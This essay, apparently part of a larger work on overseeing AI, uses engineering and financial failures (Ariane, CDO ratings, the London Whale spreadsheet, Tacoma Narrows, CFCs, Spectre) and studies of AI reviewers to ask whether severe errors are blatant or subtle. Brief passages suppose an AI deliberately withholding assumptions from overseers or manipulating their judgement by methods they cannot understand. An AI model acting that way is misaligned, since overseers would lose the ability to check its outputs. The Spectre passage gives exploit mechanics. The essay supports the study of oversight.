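These flaws all involved problems that engineers already understood: water pressure, diagonal winds, faulty sensors and numbers too large for their format. By contrast, the designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge had no adequate idea of how wind could destroy it. An overseer who asked the right question could have found each flaw with a feasible test or calculation. The Ariane board therefore recommended that reviewers identify every unstated assumption in the flight software and compare it with the equipment's limits. Overseers could ask an AI system for a similar list with each design, but it would omit any assumption that the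 system failed to identify or deliberately withheld.

### What disasters can't show

These cases show that some severe errors are not blatant, at least to competent reviewers working under ordinary conditions. We can't tell from them what share of severe errors is subtle, because the errors reviewers catch rarely make the news.

The Ariane board wrote that reviewers in a programme of that size successfully deal with "literally thousands of problems and potential failures". If they caught 2,000 and missed one, they caught 99.95 percent, and the one they missed still destroyed the rocket. The detection rate for severe errors can't be calculated from these figures, because the board didn't report how many of the thousands were severe.

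Accident records also miss some subtle errors, so there could be more of them than the records show. A latent flaw may never meet the conditions that would expose it, as with a loose roof in a town that has no storms. Engineers may also find a flaw and repair it quietly, as they did at Citicorp.

Hindsight can also make a flaw seem more obvious than it was, and sometimes the explanation of the flaw is doubtful. Engineering teachers used the Citicorp story for decades before NIST's engineers questioned whether diagonal winds had put the building in danger.

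### The airline record

Airline safety shows how much a system of checks can achieve. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million, and eight of them were fatal. There was one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights between 2021 and 2025, compared with one for every 3.5 million between 2012 and 2016. At the recent rate, a person who took one flight a day would, on average, be on a flight with a fatal accident about once in 15,000 years.

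An airliner has many parts that could cause a crash if badly designed, so a safety record this good would be impossible if dangerous design errors often reached service. The team that reviewed the 737 MAX certification criticized it but credited the FAA's process with a major role in airliners' safety record. That supports the weak claim that most severe errors are blatant, or at least that thorough checks can find most of them.

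But accident rates depend on much more than design review. Pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers and airports can all prevent a design error from causing a crash, as the third pilot did on the Lion Air flight. Aviation rules also include many lessons from decades of accidents, which reviewers didn't know when they approved earlier aircraft. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX only after two crashes had killed 346 people, and it could still do so then because the harm came one flight at a time.

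## How did wrong financial models pass expert checks?

Investors also rely on experts to approve things they can't easily check themselves. Before the 2008 financial crisis, three rating agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, graded bonds on their risk of default, meaning a failure to pay what is owed. They gave AAA, the grade for the safest bonds, to thousands of securities made from risky home loans, and many of those securities later defaulted.

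### Making safe bonds from risky loans

*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) explains how banks put many loans into a pool and sold claims on the pool in layers, called tranches. The bottom layer took the first losses, and each higher layer lost money only after the layers below it had lost everything. The top layer seemed safe because many loans would have to default together before its owners lost anything.

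Nate Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) gives an example with five loans, each with a 5 percent chance of default. If the defaults are independent, the probability that all five default is

0.05⁵ = 0.0000003125,

or about one in 3.2 million. If they are perfectly correlated, so that either all the loans default or none do, the probability is one in 20, which is 160,000 times as high. The mathematics is right in both cases, so someone who gets the wrong answer for a real pool has made a mistake only about the correlation.

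Suppose the pool has five equal layers and a loan that defaults pays nothing. The chance that each layer loses its money is then:

| Layer | Loses its money if | Independent defaults | Perfectly correlated defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | All five loans default | 0.00003% | 5% |
| **Fourth** | At least four default | 0.003% | 5% |
| **Third** | At least three default | 0.12% | 5% |
| **Second** | At least two default | 2.3% | 5% |
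| **Bottom** | At least one defaults | 22.6% | 5% |

Both columns add up to 25 percent, because correlation doesn't change the average number of defaults. It only moves losses from the bottom layer to the higher ones. An overseer who checked the 5 percent figure for every loan, or the expected loss on the whole pool, would therefore find nothing wrong.

Real loans fall between these extremes. Borrowers lose their jobs or get ill at different times, but a fall in house prices can hurt all of them at once. In an invented example, house prices have a 10 percent chance of crashing. Each loan has a 32 percent chance of default in a crash and a 2 percent chance otherwise, so its overall chance of default is still 5 percent. Most borrowers would keep paying even in a crash, but the probability that all five default is now about one in 3,000, more than a thousand times the figure for independent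 loans.

### Li's formula

To rate the layers, the agencies needed a way to get from each loan's chance of default to the chance that many would default together. Li (2000), in *On Default Correlation*, proposed using a Gaussian copula, a formula based on the bell curve. For two loans with default probabilities *p* and *q*, it is

probability that both default = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(*p*), Φ⁻¹(*q*), *ρ*).

Here Φ⁻¹ turns each probability into a point on the bell curve, so 5 percent becomes −1.645. Φ₂ is the probability that two bell-curve quantities with correlation *ρ* both fall below their respective points. If each loan has a 5 percent chance of default, the chance that both default is 0.25 percent when *ρ* is 0, about 0.7 percent when *ρ* is 0.3, about 1.2 percent when *ρ* is 0.5, and 5 percent when *ρ* is 1. The same method works for any number of loans.

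The person using the formula has to supply *ρ*. Li called the assumption of independence "obviously not realistic", because defaults rise in recessions, and wrote that there was "no unique solution" to the problem of combining the separate probabilities. He also showed how much the correlation could matter, using the example of a contract that pays a dollar if any of five borrowers defaults within two years. The contract is worth about 58 cents if the defaults are independent and 16 cents if they are perfectly correlated.

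According to Coval and colleagues, all three agencies offered rating software that used versions of the copula method.

### Layers made from other layers

Banks also combined the middle layers of many mortgage pools into a new pool, a kind of collateralized debt obligation (CDO), and divided it into layers again. Some of the new layers got AAA ratings even though everything in the pool had a lower rating.

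Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds, each bond with a 5 percent chance of default over five years. They set the correlation between defaults in the same pool at 0.2. The middle layer of each pool covered losses between 6 and 12 percent and got the lowest investment-grade rating. When they combined the 40 middle layers and divided them in the same way, the new middle layer got a AAA rating.

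That rating was highly sensitive to the assumptions behind it. Raising the correlation within the pools from 0.2 to 0.6 lowered it from AAA to C. Based on Fitch's historical figures, 95 percent of bonds rated C default within ten years. Raising each bond's chance of default from 5 to 10 percent halved the layer's expected payment. The top layer of an original pool had also started at AAA, but the same change cut its expected payment by only 0.01 percent.

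*The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie, 2011) found that the agencies also had separate groups evaluate mortgage securities and CDOs. This made it easier to miss a danger that affected the whole design, as happened when FAA groups each saw only part of the 737 MAX's software.

When US house prices fell, many of the loans failed together. Standard & Poor's had estimated a 0.12 percent chance that an AAA-rated CDO would default within five years. Silver reports that about 28 percent of them defaulted, more than 200 times the predicted rate. By late 2008, banks, insurers and asset managers had written down the value of their holdings by about $520 billion, according to figures in *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009).

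Correlation explains only part of that gap. Coval and colleagues point out that lenders had also been making worse loans, and that forced sales reduced what investors could recover after a default. But loans pooled from the same regions and years were especially likely to default together, and the second round of layering magnified every error.

### Warnings before the crash

People could find the weak assumption without advanced mathematics. In March 2007 an employee of First Pacific Advisors, an investment firm, asked Fitch on a conference call what drove its mortgage ratings. Fitch's staff said they relied on borrowers' credit scores and on house prices continuing to rise by a few percent a year, as they had for 50 years. The employee asked what would happen if prices fell by 1 or 2 percent for a long time. By the firm's account, Fitch's staff said their models would "break down completely"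 and the damage might reach the AA or AAA layers.

There were also earlier warnings about the copula. MacKenzie and Spears (2013), in *‘The Formula That Killed Wall Street’*, describe its part in a little-known 2005 financial crisis. The Rumpus' *copula mori* (2009) recalls a 2005 *Wall Street Journal* story about a formula that had "Burned Some Big Investors". Salmon (2009), in *Recipe for Disaster*, writes that people largely ignored warnings about the formula's limits because it was making them so much money. Many of the managers who could have stopped its use didn't understand the specialists' arguments.

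### Reasons to accept the ratings

The banks that created the securities paid the agencies to rate them. In 2006 Moody's earned 44 percent of its revenue from rating such securities, compared with 32 percent from rating ordinary corporate bonds. Banks could hold half as much capital against AAA securities as against other investment-grade securities, and investors got a higher return from these AAA securities than from AAA corporate bonds.

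Some of the people doing the ratings had doubts. Coval and colleagues quote emails that US regulators found at one agency. An analyst complained that the agency's model missed half the risk in a deal, and a manager hoped that everyone would be "wealthy and retired by the time this house of cards falters".

The agencies didn't always follow their own models, either. Griffin and Tang found that one agency often adjusted its CDO ratings above what its main model supported, and that 91.2 percent of the AAA-rated CDOs they examined met only its standard for AA. By the agency's own model and standards, the AAA layers would have averaged BBB, near the bottom of investment grade. An overseer who approved the model still wouldn't have known whether the ratings came from it.

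But many people probably did believe the ratings. In 2005 a committee of central bankers concluded that the agencies' conflicts of interest were no worse for these securities than for ordinary bonds, because an agency that gave bad ratings would damage its reputation. Banks also kept large amounts of the securities' top layers. They hadn't managed to sell all of these layers, but if they had expected them to fail, they would have had a strong reason to get rid of them sooner.

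### The London Whale

The 2008 financial crisis gave banks good reason to distrust their risk models. But in 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on trades by its chief investment office, which invested the bank's spare cash. Other traders called one of the office's London traders the "London Whale" because the positions were so large.

The office measured its risk partly by value at risk, or VaR, which here meant the daily loss it expected to exceed on only 5 percent of days. In January 2012 its trades pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit. Later that month the bank's model reviewers approved a new model for calculating the office's VaR, which lowered the figure. The bank first reported that the office's VaR had averaged $67 million in the first quarter. In May it went back to the old model, which gave an average of $129 million for the same quarter.

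JPMorgan's own report on the losses, published in January 2013, found several errors in the new model. One was in a spreadsheet that measured how much certain rates had changed, including estimates of how likely companies were to default. The modeller had meant to calculate

change = (new rate − old rate) ÷ average of the two rates,

but the spreadsheet divided by their sum. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the change should have been 10 ÷ 105, or 9.5 percent. The spreadsheet gave 10 ÷ 210, or 4.8 percent. The sum of two numbers is always twice their average, so every change came out at half its true size. The bank concluded that this had probably halved the measured volatility and lowered the VaR.

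A reviewer who compared the formula with the modeller's description could have found this error. The reviewers noticed that staff were copying figures between spreadsheets by hand, which can easily introduce mistakes, but approved the model anyway. According to *JPMorgan flaws should ring alarms everywhere*, some inputs were out of date, and someone elsewhere in the bank spotted a calculation error. Staff treated that error as a one-off. The employee who ran the model reported to its creator, which probably made it harder to raise problems.

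The losses themselves were a sign that the risk estimate was wrong. Ina Drew, who ran the office, described one day's loss as an event of eight standard deviations. On a bell curve, that should happen once in several trillion years, so a faulty estimate is far more likely. Correcting a volatility figure that was half its true size would still leave a loss of four standard deviations, which should happen only about once in 125 years, so the spreadsheet error alone is an unlikely explanation.

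The wrong VaR was only one cause of the losses. Traders chose the positions, and managers let them grow even though other risk measures had also gone over their limits. But a correct VaR would have made the positions harder to defend.

### Hidden or convenient?

The spreadsheet error halved the reported risk, which suited the traders, and anyone who checked the formula could have found it. If the error had doubled the reported risk, the traders would have had to cut their positions, which would have given them a strong reason to track it down. Selection for approval similarly favors convenient errors when reviewers look hardest for mistakes in results they dislike.

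The error in the mortgage ratings was partly hidden. Specialists knew that the ratings depended on correlation, and anyone who asked Fitch the right question could learn that they also depended on house prices. But nobody knew the right correlation. Lending on this scale to borrowers with poor credit was new, so there was little data on how such loans would behave when house prices fell nationwide. Investors who saw only "AAA" had even less chance of noticing a problem.

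Overseers could still have rejected the ratings without knowing the right correlation. Coval and colleagues recommend that agencies include their uncertainty about the inputs in the calculation, though far fewer securities would then get AAA. In the example with five loans, suppose a rater is 99 percent sure that the defaults are independent and thinks there is a 1 percent chance that they are perfectly correlated. The probability that all five default is then

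0.99 × 0.0000003125 + 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0005,

or about one in 2,000. The same caution applies to an AI safety assessment that combines many studies as if they were independent. A reviewer could go through the calculation that gives one in 3.2 million line by line and find no mistake, but a 1 percent doubt about whether the loans fail together makes the risk 1,600 times as high.

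## What happens when reviewers have no concept of the hazard?

The engineers who approved the Sleipner A platform knew that water pressure can break a concrete wall, but they overlooked that hazard in the design. A better calculation would have revealed it. Reviewers are worse off when nobody has yet thought of the hazard, because they don't know what to calculate or test.

*Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), the European Environment Agency's collection of case histories about harmful chemicals and technologies, calls this condition ignorance. Its chapter *Twelve late lessons* distinguishes ignorance from risk and uncertainty. A gambler rolling a fair die faces risk, because the outcomes and their probabilities are known. If the die may be loaded, the gambler faces uncertainty, because the outcomes are known but the probabilities aren't. Ignorance covers whatever the gambler hasn't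 thought of, such as a fire in the casino.

More time helps only with hazards that reviewers might think of. As with the Alignment Research Center's catastrophe detector, repeated checks help only if each one has some chance of succeeding. If the idea of the hazard doesn't exist yet, that chance is close to zero, so neither a hundred more hours of the same checking nor extra reviewers with the same training will help much.

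### The Tacoma Narrows Bridge

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened on July 1, 1940, with the third-longest suspension span in the world. Its designer, Leon Moisseiff, was a leading expert on suspension bridges. He treated the wind as a steady sideways push, and the narrow, shallow deck could withstand a much harder push than it ever received.

On November 7, in a wind of about 65 kilometres an hour, the deck began to twist, with one edge rising as the other fell. Tilting the deck changed the flow of air around it, and the changed flow pushed the deck further in the direction it was already turning. A simplified equation for the motion is

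*Iθ″* + (*c* − *a*)*θ′* + *kθ* = 0.

Here *θ* is the angle of the deck, *θ′* is how fast it is turning and *θ″* is how fast that speed is changing. *I* measures how hard the deck is to turn, *k* is its stiffness, *c* is the friction that slows the motion, and *a* is the wind's push in the direction of the motion. While *a* is smaller than *c*, any twisting dies away. Once *a* is larger, each twist is bigger than the last, even in a steady wind. If each were 5 percent bigger, the twisting would double about every 14 twists, which would take a little over a minute at the Tacoma deck's rate of about 12 twists a minute. The main span fell after roughly an hour.

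Moisseiff's calculations had no term like *a*, so a reviewer could have checked every line and found no mistake. The deck had bounced up and down in light winds since before the bridge opened, but engineers knew it could bear the loads they had calculated and didn't expect the motion to destroy it.

Aircraft engineers already knew about this kind of self-reinforcing motion, which they called flutter. They had studied it since the First World War, and Theodore Theodorsen had published a mathematical theory of it in 1935. Wind had also wrecked earlier suspension bridges. The deck of the Brighton Chain Pier in England twisted in a storm in 1836 before part of it collapsed. Suspension bridges had faced the hazard for more than a century by the time engineers recognised it, after the Tacoma bridge had stood for only four months.

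### Chlorofluorocarbons

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) passed the safety checks of their time because they were safe in the ways people checked. According to Schummer (2020), in *The Chemical Prediction of Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, the chemist Frederic Swarts first made one in 1891 but saw no commercial use for such unreactive compounds. In the 1930s a team at General Motors turned them into refrigerants. Earlier refrigerants, such as ammonia and methyl chloride, could leak and poison people or catch fire, but CFCs were neither toxic nor flammable. Production of the two main CFCs rose from about 20,000 tons in 1945 to more than 800,000 in 1974.

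In 1971 the scientist James Lovelock found a CFC in every air sample from a voyage between England and Antarctica. He wanted to use the gases to trace how air moves. According to *The Discovery of Global Warming*, Lovelock said in 1973 that their presence posed "no conceivable hazard".

F. Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, wondered what eventually happened to the molecules. In his *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry* (Rowland, 1995), he recalls that neither he nor his colleague Mario Molina had much experience with the chemistry of the atmosphere. They went through the usual ways that gases leave the lower air. Sunlight breaks up some molecules, rain dissolves others, and most of the rest react with compounds in the air. None of these processes removed CFCs. The molecules therefore had to drift upwards for decades until, at a height of about 25 to 30 kilometres, ultraviolet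 light broke them apart and released chlorine atoms. Each atom could then take part in two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first reaction destroys a molecule of ozone (O₃), the gas that shields life on the ground from ultraviolet light. The second releases the chlorine atom, which can then repeat the cycle. Rowland estimates that each chlorine atom destroys about 100,000 ozone molecules.

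Molina and Rowland published their prediction in 1974, some four decades after industrial production began. Schummer reports that the work took only four months because other scientists had already published all the data it needed. Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had found the pair of chlorine reactions earlier in 1973, while studying volcanoes and the exhaust of the planned space shuttle. By late 1973 a reviewer only had to combine existing findings about the chemistry, much of which a reviewer in the 1930s would have had to discover first.

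Open-ended research can find a hazard that checking against a list of known dangers would miss. Rowland, for example, didn't need to suspect harm to ozone to ask where CFC molecules went. Such research can therefore help even when nobody knows where to look, which is when Schummer argues that risk analysis is useless.

The 1974 prediction overstated how fast ozone would disappear. Even so, the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in December 1978, about ten years before measurements confirmed a worldwide loss.

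### The ozone readings from Antarctica

Scientists who expected CFCs to damage ozone still didn't expect a hole over Antarctica. According to Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, models predicted a global loss of about 1 percent per decade. In May 1985, Joe Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that average October ozone over their station had fallen from 300–320 Dobson units (the standard measure) in the 1960s to below 200. Rowland called this the "greatest surprise" of the affair. The loss depended on reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles that form in the cold polar winter. Molina and Rowland had left such reactions out in 1974 because almost nothing was known about them.

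According to a popular story, NASA's satellite had recorded the ozone hole for years, but its software threw out the low readings. The European Environment Agency chapter gives a milder version, in which the results were "considered suspect and set aside". Schummer writes that NASA seems to have mistaken them for errors over several years.

Pukelsheim (1990), in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, looked into the story and printed a reply from Richard McPeters of NASA, who wrote that the software flagged readings below 180 units as doubtful but didn't delete them. In mid-1984, while processing data from October 1983, the staff noticed a sudden jump in flags. They compared the readings with data from a ground station at the South Pole, which had reported about 300 units. The station's figure was wrong because its operators had measured at the wrong wavelengths.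 RealClimate (2017) adds that the satellite's readings outside the polar region looked normal, so a broken sensor was an unlikely explanation. The British station's data could have shown which readings were right, but they weren't in the shared archive.

New readings from the South Pole in October 1984 matched the satellite's measurements. NASA's team submitted a summary of its results to a conference that December, five months before the British paper appeared.

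McPeters was defending his own team, but the conference summary and the station scientists' public withdrawal of their 1983 figures support his account. The claim that software discarded the readings is therefore wrong. Expectations still shaped the software, which estimated ozone using standard profiles based on earlier measurements. These profiles ranged from 200 to 650 units, and the software couldn't reliably process values far outside that range. NASA's staff sensibly made an extra check, but it misled them into doubting a correct reading.

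### Side channels

For years, people reviewing encryption software asked whether its mathematics was sound and whether the program followed it correctly. In 1996 the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed that an attacker could find a secret key by timing the program. RSA, a widely used method first described in 1977, can decrypt a message by working through the binary digits of the key. In the simplest version, the program squares once for every digit and multiplies once more for every 1, so 1011 takes seven steps and 1000 takes five. With timings from many messages, an attacker could work out the digits one by one.

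A side channel is a leak of this kind, through a system's timing, power use or other physical behaviour rather than its intended output. Kocher later helped to find one in the processors themselves. Since about 1995, many processors have saved time by predicting what a program will do next and working ahead. If the prediction is wrong, they discard the results. In January 2018, researchers disclosed two types of attack that exploit this, Spectre and Meltdown. Code like this is open to Spectre:

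```c
if (x < data_length)              /* the length check */
    y = table[data[x] * 4096];
```

This code has the kind of length check whose absence caused the Heartbleed bug. An attacker first supplies many valid values of *x*, so that the processor predicts the check will succeed. The attacker then supplies a value that is too large. Before the check finishes, the processor reads beyond the end of the data, where it may find a letter of someone's password, and fetches the table entry for that letter. It then discards the results, but the fetched entry stays in the cache, a small, fast memory. By timing reads of each entry, the attacker can tell which one is in the cache and so learn the letter.

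A reviewer who read the code would find the check correct. A formal proof that the program never returns data from beyond the end of the list could also be correct. Such proofs usually cover the results a program computes but not its timing or the contents of the cache, so a proof checker would have accepted it.

Parts of the idea were much older. In 1943 an engineer at Bell Telephone noticed that a military encryption machine gave off electrical signals that could reveal the secret message to someone at a distance, but the US government kept this research classified for decades. In 1995, Olin Sibert, Phillip Porras and Robert Lindell warned that the caches in Intel processors could leak information through timing.

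### Ideas that existed elsewhere

| Technology | Introduced | Hazard recognised | Gap | Where part of the idea existed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tacoma Narrows Bridge** | July 1940 | November 1940 | 4 months | Aircraft engineering |
| **CFCs** | 1930s | 1974 | About 40 years | Research on volcanoes and rocket exhaust |
| **RSA encryption** | 1977 | 1996 | 19 years | Secret military research |
| **Processors that work ahead** | 1995 | 2018 | About 22 years | Research on timing and caches |

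The agency's editors distinguish institutional ignorance, where someone in society has the relevant knowledge but the decision-makers don't, from societal ignorance, where nobody has it. Better communication can fix institutional ignorance, but societal ignorance requires new research. Tacoma was largely a case of institutional ignorance, since aircraft engineers could have explained flutter to bridge designers. CFCs began as a case of societal ignorance but were closer to institutional ignorance by 1973. People at the time had no reason to connect volcanoes with refrigerators, even though it is easy in hindsight to see which pieces of knowledge mattered. The table leaves out any hazard that nobody has recognised yet, so it may be missing the longest gaps.

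Ignorance of this kind may not be the most common cause of environmental harm. In most of the *Late lessons* cases, somebody gave an early warning and nobody acted on it, according to *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the 2013 sequel. But the editors of the 2001 volume asked each author to identify the first credible warning, which may have favoured cases that had one. The volume's *Conclusions* accept that some costly consequences "could not have been" foreseen.

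### Caution without a concept

The editors suggest some warning signs that don't require anyone to know what will go wrong. CFCs were artificial, lasted a long time and spread everywhere, so people could have known from the start that any problem they caused would take many years to go away. An overseer could similarly ask how far the effects of an output will spread and whether anyone can undo them.

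Processors that run instructions before knowing whether they are needed were, like CFCs, new, long-lasting and widely used, but they made computers much faster. Companies could also reduce the danger from Spectre with updates once they knew about it, while nobody could do the same for CFCs already in the air. Signs such as novelty, durability and wide use are better for identifying where a mistake would be hard to reverse than for identifying which products are harmful.

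Critics of this kind of caution say it leads to needless rules. Hansen and Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms and judged that only four really were false alarms. In one, the US government set out in 1976 to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came. About 40 million people got the vaccine, and the programme led to some deaths. The other three concerned the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize.

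They counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted and later evidence showed with high confidence that the suspected risk didn't exist. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, but in another third the evidence was still unsettled, so some of those may yet prove to be false alarms. They also excluded the scare over the measles vaccine and autism because no regulator had restricted the vaccine, although some parents stopped vaccinating their children. The list contains only cases that someone had already called mistaken, so four out of 88 isn't the error rate of precautionary rules. It also can't show how many harmless, useful outputs an overseer would lose by rejecting whatever seemed new and hard to undo.

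### The air conditioner

In his list for MIRI, Yudkowsky uses the example of people in the thirteenth century puzzling over an air conditioner's design to argue that people can fail to understand a design because they lack the concepts behind it. He applies this above all to the human mind, which people understand poorly and which has odd weaknesses, such as susceptibility to optical illusions and hypnosis. He grants that a superintelligence might be unable to beat a person at something as simple as noughts and crosses, but he expects that it could influence people by methods they wouldn't understand even if they saw them. In that case, the output might exploit the overseer's own judgement.

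One reply is that an AI able to use an unknown principle might also be able to explain it. A teacher could let a thirteenth-century scholar feel strong alcohol cool the skin as it dries, then build up to a machine that evaporates a liquid and condenses it again. The historical cases partly support this reply. Chemists could follow Molina and Rowland's argument once it was published, and programmers could test the Spectre attack.

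The reply holds only if the AI can explain in words why its design works. The hypothetical AI that designs drugs by predicting how chemicals act on the body has no such explanation. The AI must also be honest, and the overseers must have time to learn what may be an entirely new science.

Even a good explanation of how something works may leave out the harm it does. In the 1930s, engineers could explain why an air conditioner cooled the air. They filled many of the machines with CFCs, but no one knew then that the gas would damage the ozone layer once it leaked out. An AI could likewise teach overseers how its invention works without knowing the worst harm it would do.

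## Can AI reviewers make subtle errors visible?

Nobody noticed the gap in Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years, but anyone could confirm it once Heawood drew a map that exposed it. If AI reviewers can point to a flaw and supply the evidence, they might similarly make errors blatant to overseers who, without help, would have accepted them.

OpenAI tested early versions of this idea. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) trained a language model to criticise summaries. People who saw its criticisms found about 50 percent more flaws than people working alone, and the criticisms also helped people find flaws in summaries that people had written to be misleading. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model trained to find bugs that people had inserted into code. For naturally occurring bugs,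 evaluators preferred its criticisms to those of paid human reviewers 63 percent of the time. CriticGPT sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it did so less often than CriticGPT alone.

A careful person could have judged most of the outputs in these experiments. Errors that skilled people had missed for years are a harder test of AI reviewers.

### Old bugs in well-tested software

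In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers gave an AI agent a program's source code and asked it to find a vulnerability. The agent read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to test its guess. If it found something, it wrote a report that included an attack exploiting the flaw. The researchers pointed each agent at a different file so that the agents wouldn't all find the same bug, and then had another agent check whether each report was real and important.

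One of the bugs was a 16-year-old error in FFmpeg, a program that many video services use. A common video format divides each frame into slices, and FFmpeg keeps a table showing which slice each part of the picture belongs to. It first fills the table with the number 65,535, meaning "no slice yet". Ordinary frames have a handful of slices, so this causes no trouble. But if an attacker makes a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from zero, the last one is number 65,535. FFmpeg then treats an empty position as part of that slice and writes outside its memory.

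Anthropic's April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. Running the line exposed the flaw only if the frame had enough slices. The flaw was not especially severe, since Carlini and colleagues thought an attacker would struggle to do more than crash the program.

The oldest bug had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash a machine remotely. OpenBSD compared positions in a stream of data by subtracting one from the other, which works only when they are less than about two billion apart. An attacker could send a position so far away that OpenBSD treated it as both before one point and after a later one. The program then took a step its programmers had thought impossible, and crashed. Carlini and colleagues ran the search on OpenBSD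 a thousand times for less than $20,000. The run that found this bug cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

Most of the bugs they describe involve a program using memory it shouldn't. A standard tool detects this when it happens, so people can confirm a report by running the attack. When the researchers sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, the developers confirmed all of them.

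Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports larger numbers. Mythos Preview had flagged 6,202 vulnerabilities in open-source projects that it rated high or critical. Experts, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6 percent were real, but only 62.4 percent were both real and as severe as the model had estimated. The model was therefore better at finding flaws than at judging their severity.

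Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) rejects the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding software flaws, and objects that Anthropic withheld the details and that almost none of the flaws had been fixed. Anthropic says it withholds details so that attackers can't use them before a fix exists. It has published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports so that outsiders can later check that it had them. Whether or not other models can do as well, the bugs in FFmpeg and OpenBSD are public and fixed, and both had gone undetected despite years of expert attention.

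Once AI could find flaws this quickly, people could not confirm and repair them fast enough, and a flaw remains dangerous until they do. By late May the projects' maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious bugs reported to them, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck calculated that only 9.8 percent of the findings had reached a maintainer.

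### Reviews of scientific papers

Few scientific claims have a test as decisive as a crash. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI models, which could also read the papers' supplementary files and code. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence.

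OpenAI's GPT-5.2 met all three standards in 60.0 percent of its criticisms, compared with 48.2 percent for the human reviewer the scientists chose as best on each paper. GPT-5.2's criticisms were less often correct (86.2 percent against 92.3 percent), but the correct ones were more often significant.

These percentages are shares of the criticisms reviewers made, not of the errors in a paper. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while people could make as many as they liked. The scientists judged that a higher proportion of GPT-5.2's criticisms met all three standards, but that the best human reviewers made more criticisms that did (544, compared with 259).

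Of the criticisms the AI reviewers made, 26 percent were ones that no human reviewer had raised, and about 82 percent of those were correct. But the three AI reviewers together made only 46 percent of the criticisms that people made. They often pointed to the same part of a paper as a human reviewer but found a different problem with it. They also tended to lose track of material spread over several files and to misunderstand the usual methods of a specialised field. Using both kinds of reviewer would therefore expose more errors than using either alone.

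### Patches that pass their tests

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 to decide whether to accept each of 90 patches (proposed repairs) for Django, a popular tool for building websites. AI agents had written the patches, which all passed the tests in a standard benchmark. Stricter tests and a later check of the labels marked 55 as wrong. Claude could read the code and run its own tests, but it couldn't see the stricter tests or the official repair.

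Opus 5.5 has a setting for how much work it does before answering. The table shows how many wrong patches it accepted at each setting. The last column leaves out 32 patches whose labels are open to dispute.

| Effort | All 55 wrong patches | The 23 less disputed |
|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 37 (67%) | 13 (57%) |
| **Medium** | 26 (47%) | 9 (39%) |
| **High** | 25 (45%) | 8 (35%) |

The dispute is about what the patches were supposed to do. The researchers based the stricter labels partly on tests derived from the official repair, which may do more than the original bug report asked for. In those 32 cases, the report may not have required the behaviour that the patch got wrong, so accepting the patch could have been reasonable. However, Opus 5.5 classified the cases, and it may have had the same blind spots as a judge that it had as a reviewer. Only six patches clearly broke a requirement in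 the report, and Opus accepted one of them at high effort.

Opus rejected only two of the 35 correct patches at each setting. If one patch in six were wrong before review, about 9 percent of the patches it accepted at high effort would still be wrong, roughly half the original rate. Shen develops an AI coding tool that uses this kind of review, and Zhang is at the same company, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. They still conclude that no setting provides a strong safeguard.

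For 14 of the 25 wrong patches that Opus accepted at high effort, its written review described the defect but did not treat it as a reason to reject the patch. An overseer who read only "pass" would have missed these defects. Reading the full reviews would help in such cases, but it would also use up some of the time that AI review is supposed to save.

Knowing the right answer didn't seem to help either. The researchers asked Opus to write the official repairs from memory. At high effort, it accepted 57 percent of the wrong patches when it could fully recall the bug's repair, and 31 percent when it could only partly recall it. It may have accepted patches because they resembled the repair it remembered, though the bugs whose repairs it fully recalled may also have been harder to review.

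### Choosing between research proposals

Overseers of AI safety research also need to know which work is worth doing, and they can't settle that with a stricter test. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) measures how well AI models predict experts' preferences between safety research proposals. Ten researchers scored proposals written by an AI, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher confidently preferred one by a wide margin.

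The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experts would have agreed with that preference 77 percent of the time. Fable 5 scored only 48 percent at low effort, so more reasoning appeared to help. But every other model they tested, including the newer Claude Opus 5, scored within the range that guessing could produce.

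Some of the models' mistakes had nothing to do with the research. Swapping the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to.

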